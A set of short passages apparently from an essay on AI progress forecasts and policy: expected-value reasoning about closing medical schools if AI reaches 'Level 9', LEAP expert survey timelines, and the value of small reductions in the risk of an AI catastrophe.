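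The same 35% is a poor reason to adopt a plan that works only if AI reaches Level 9. Suppose a country closes half its medical schools because it expects AI to do most of a doctor's work. This saves $50 billion if AI reaches Level 9, but costs $100 billion if it doesn't, because the country runs short of doctors. The closures make sense only if the probability of Level 9 is above 67%. Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was a bet of this kind.

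LEAP's 2027 and 2030 results on driverless taxis and AI-discovered drugs should show whether AI is changing industries as fast as the experts expect. A government can wait for some of that evidence before rewriting its school curriculum. It has less time to prepare for the dangers of rapid progress. If an AI-driven accident or attack does kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert sees an even chance that it will happen by 2035.

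A level's share of the total expected impact doesn't determine how much of a budget it should get. Level 10 may account for 80% of the total, but spending on Level 10 is wasted if it doesn't change what happens. When spending does help, even a small improvement can be very valuable. If progress is rapid, a policy that cut the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 10% to 9% would save at least 8 million lives in expectation.
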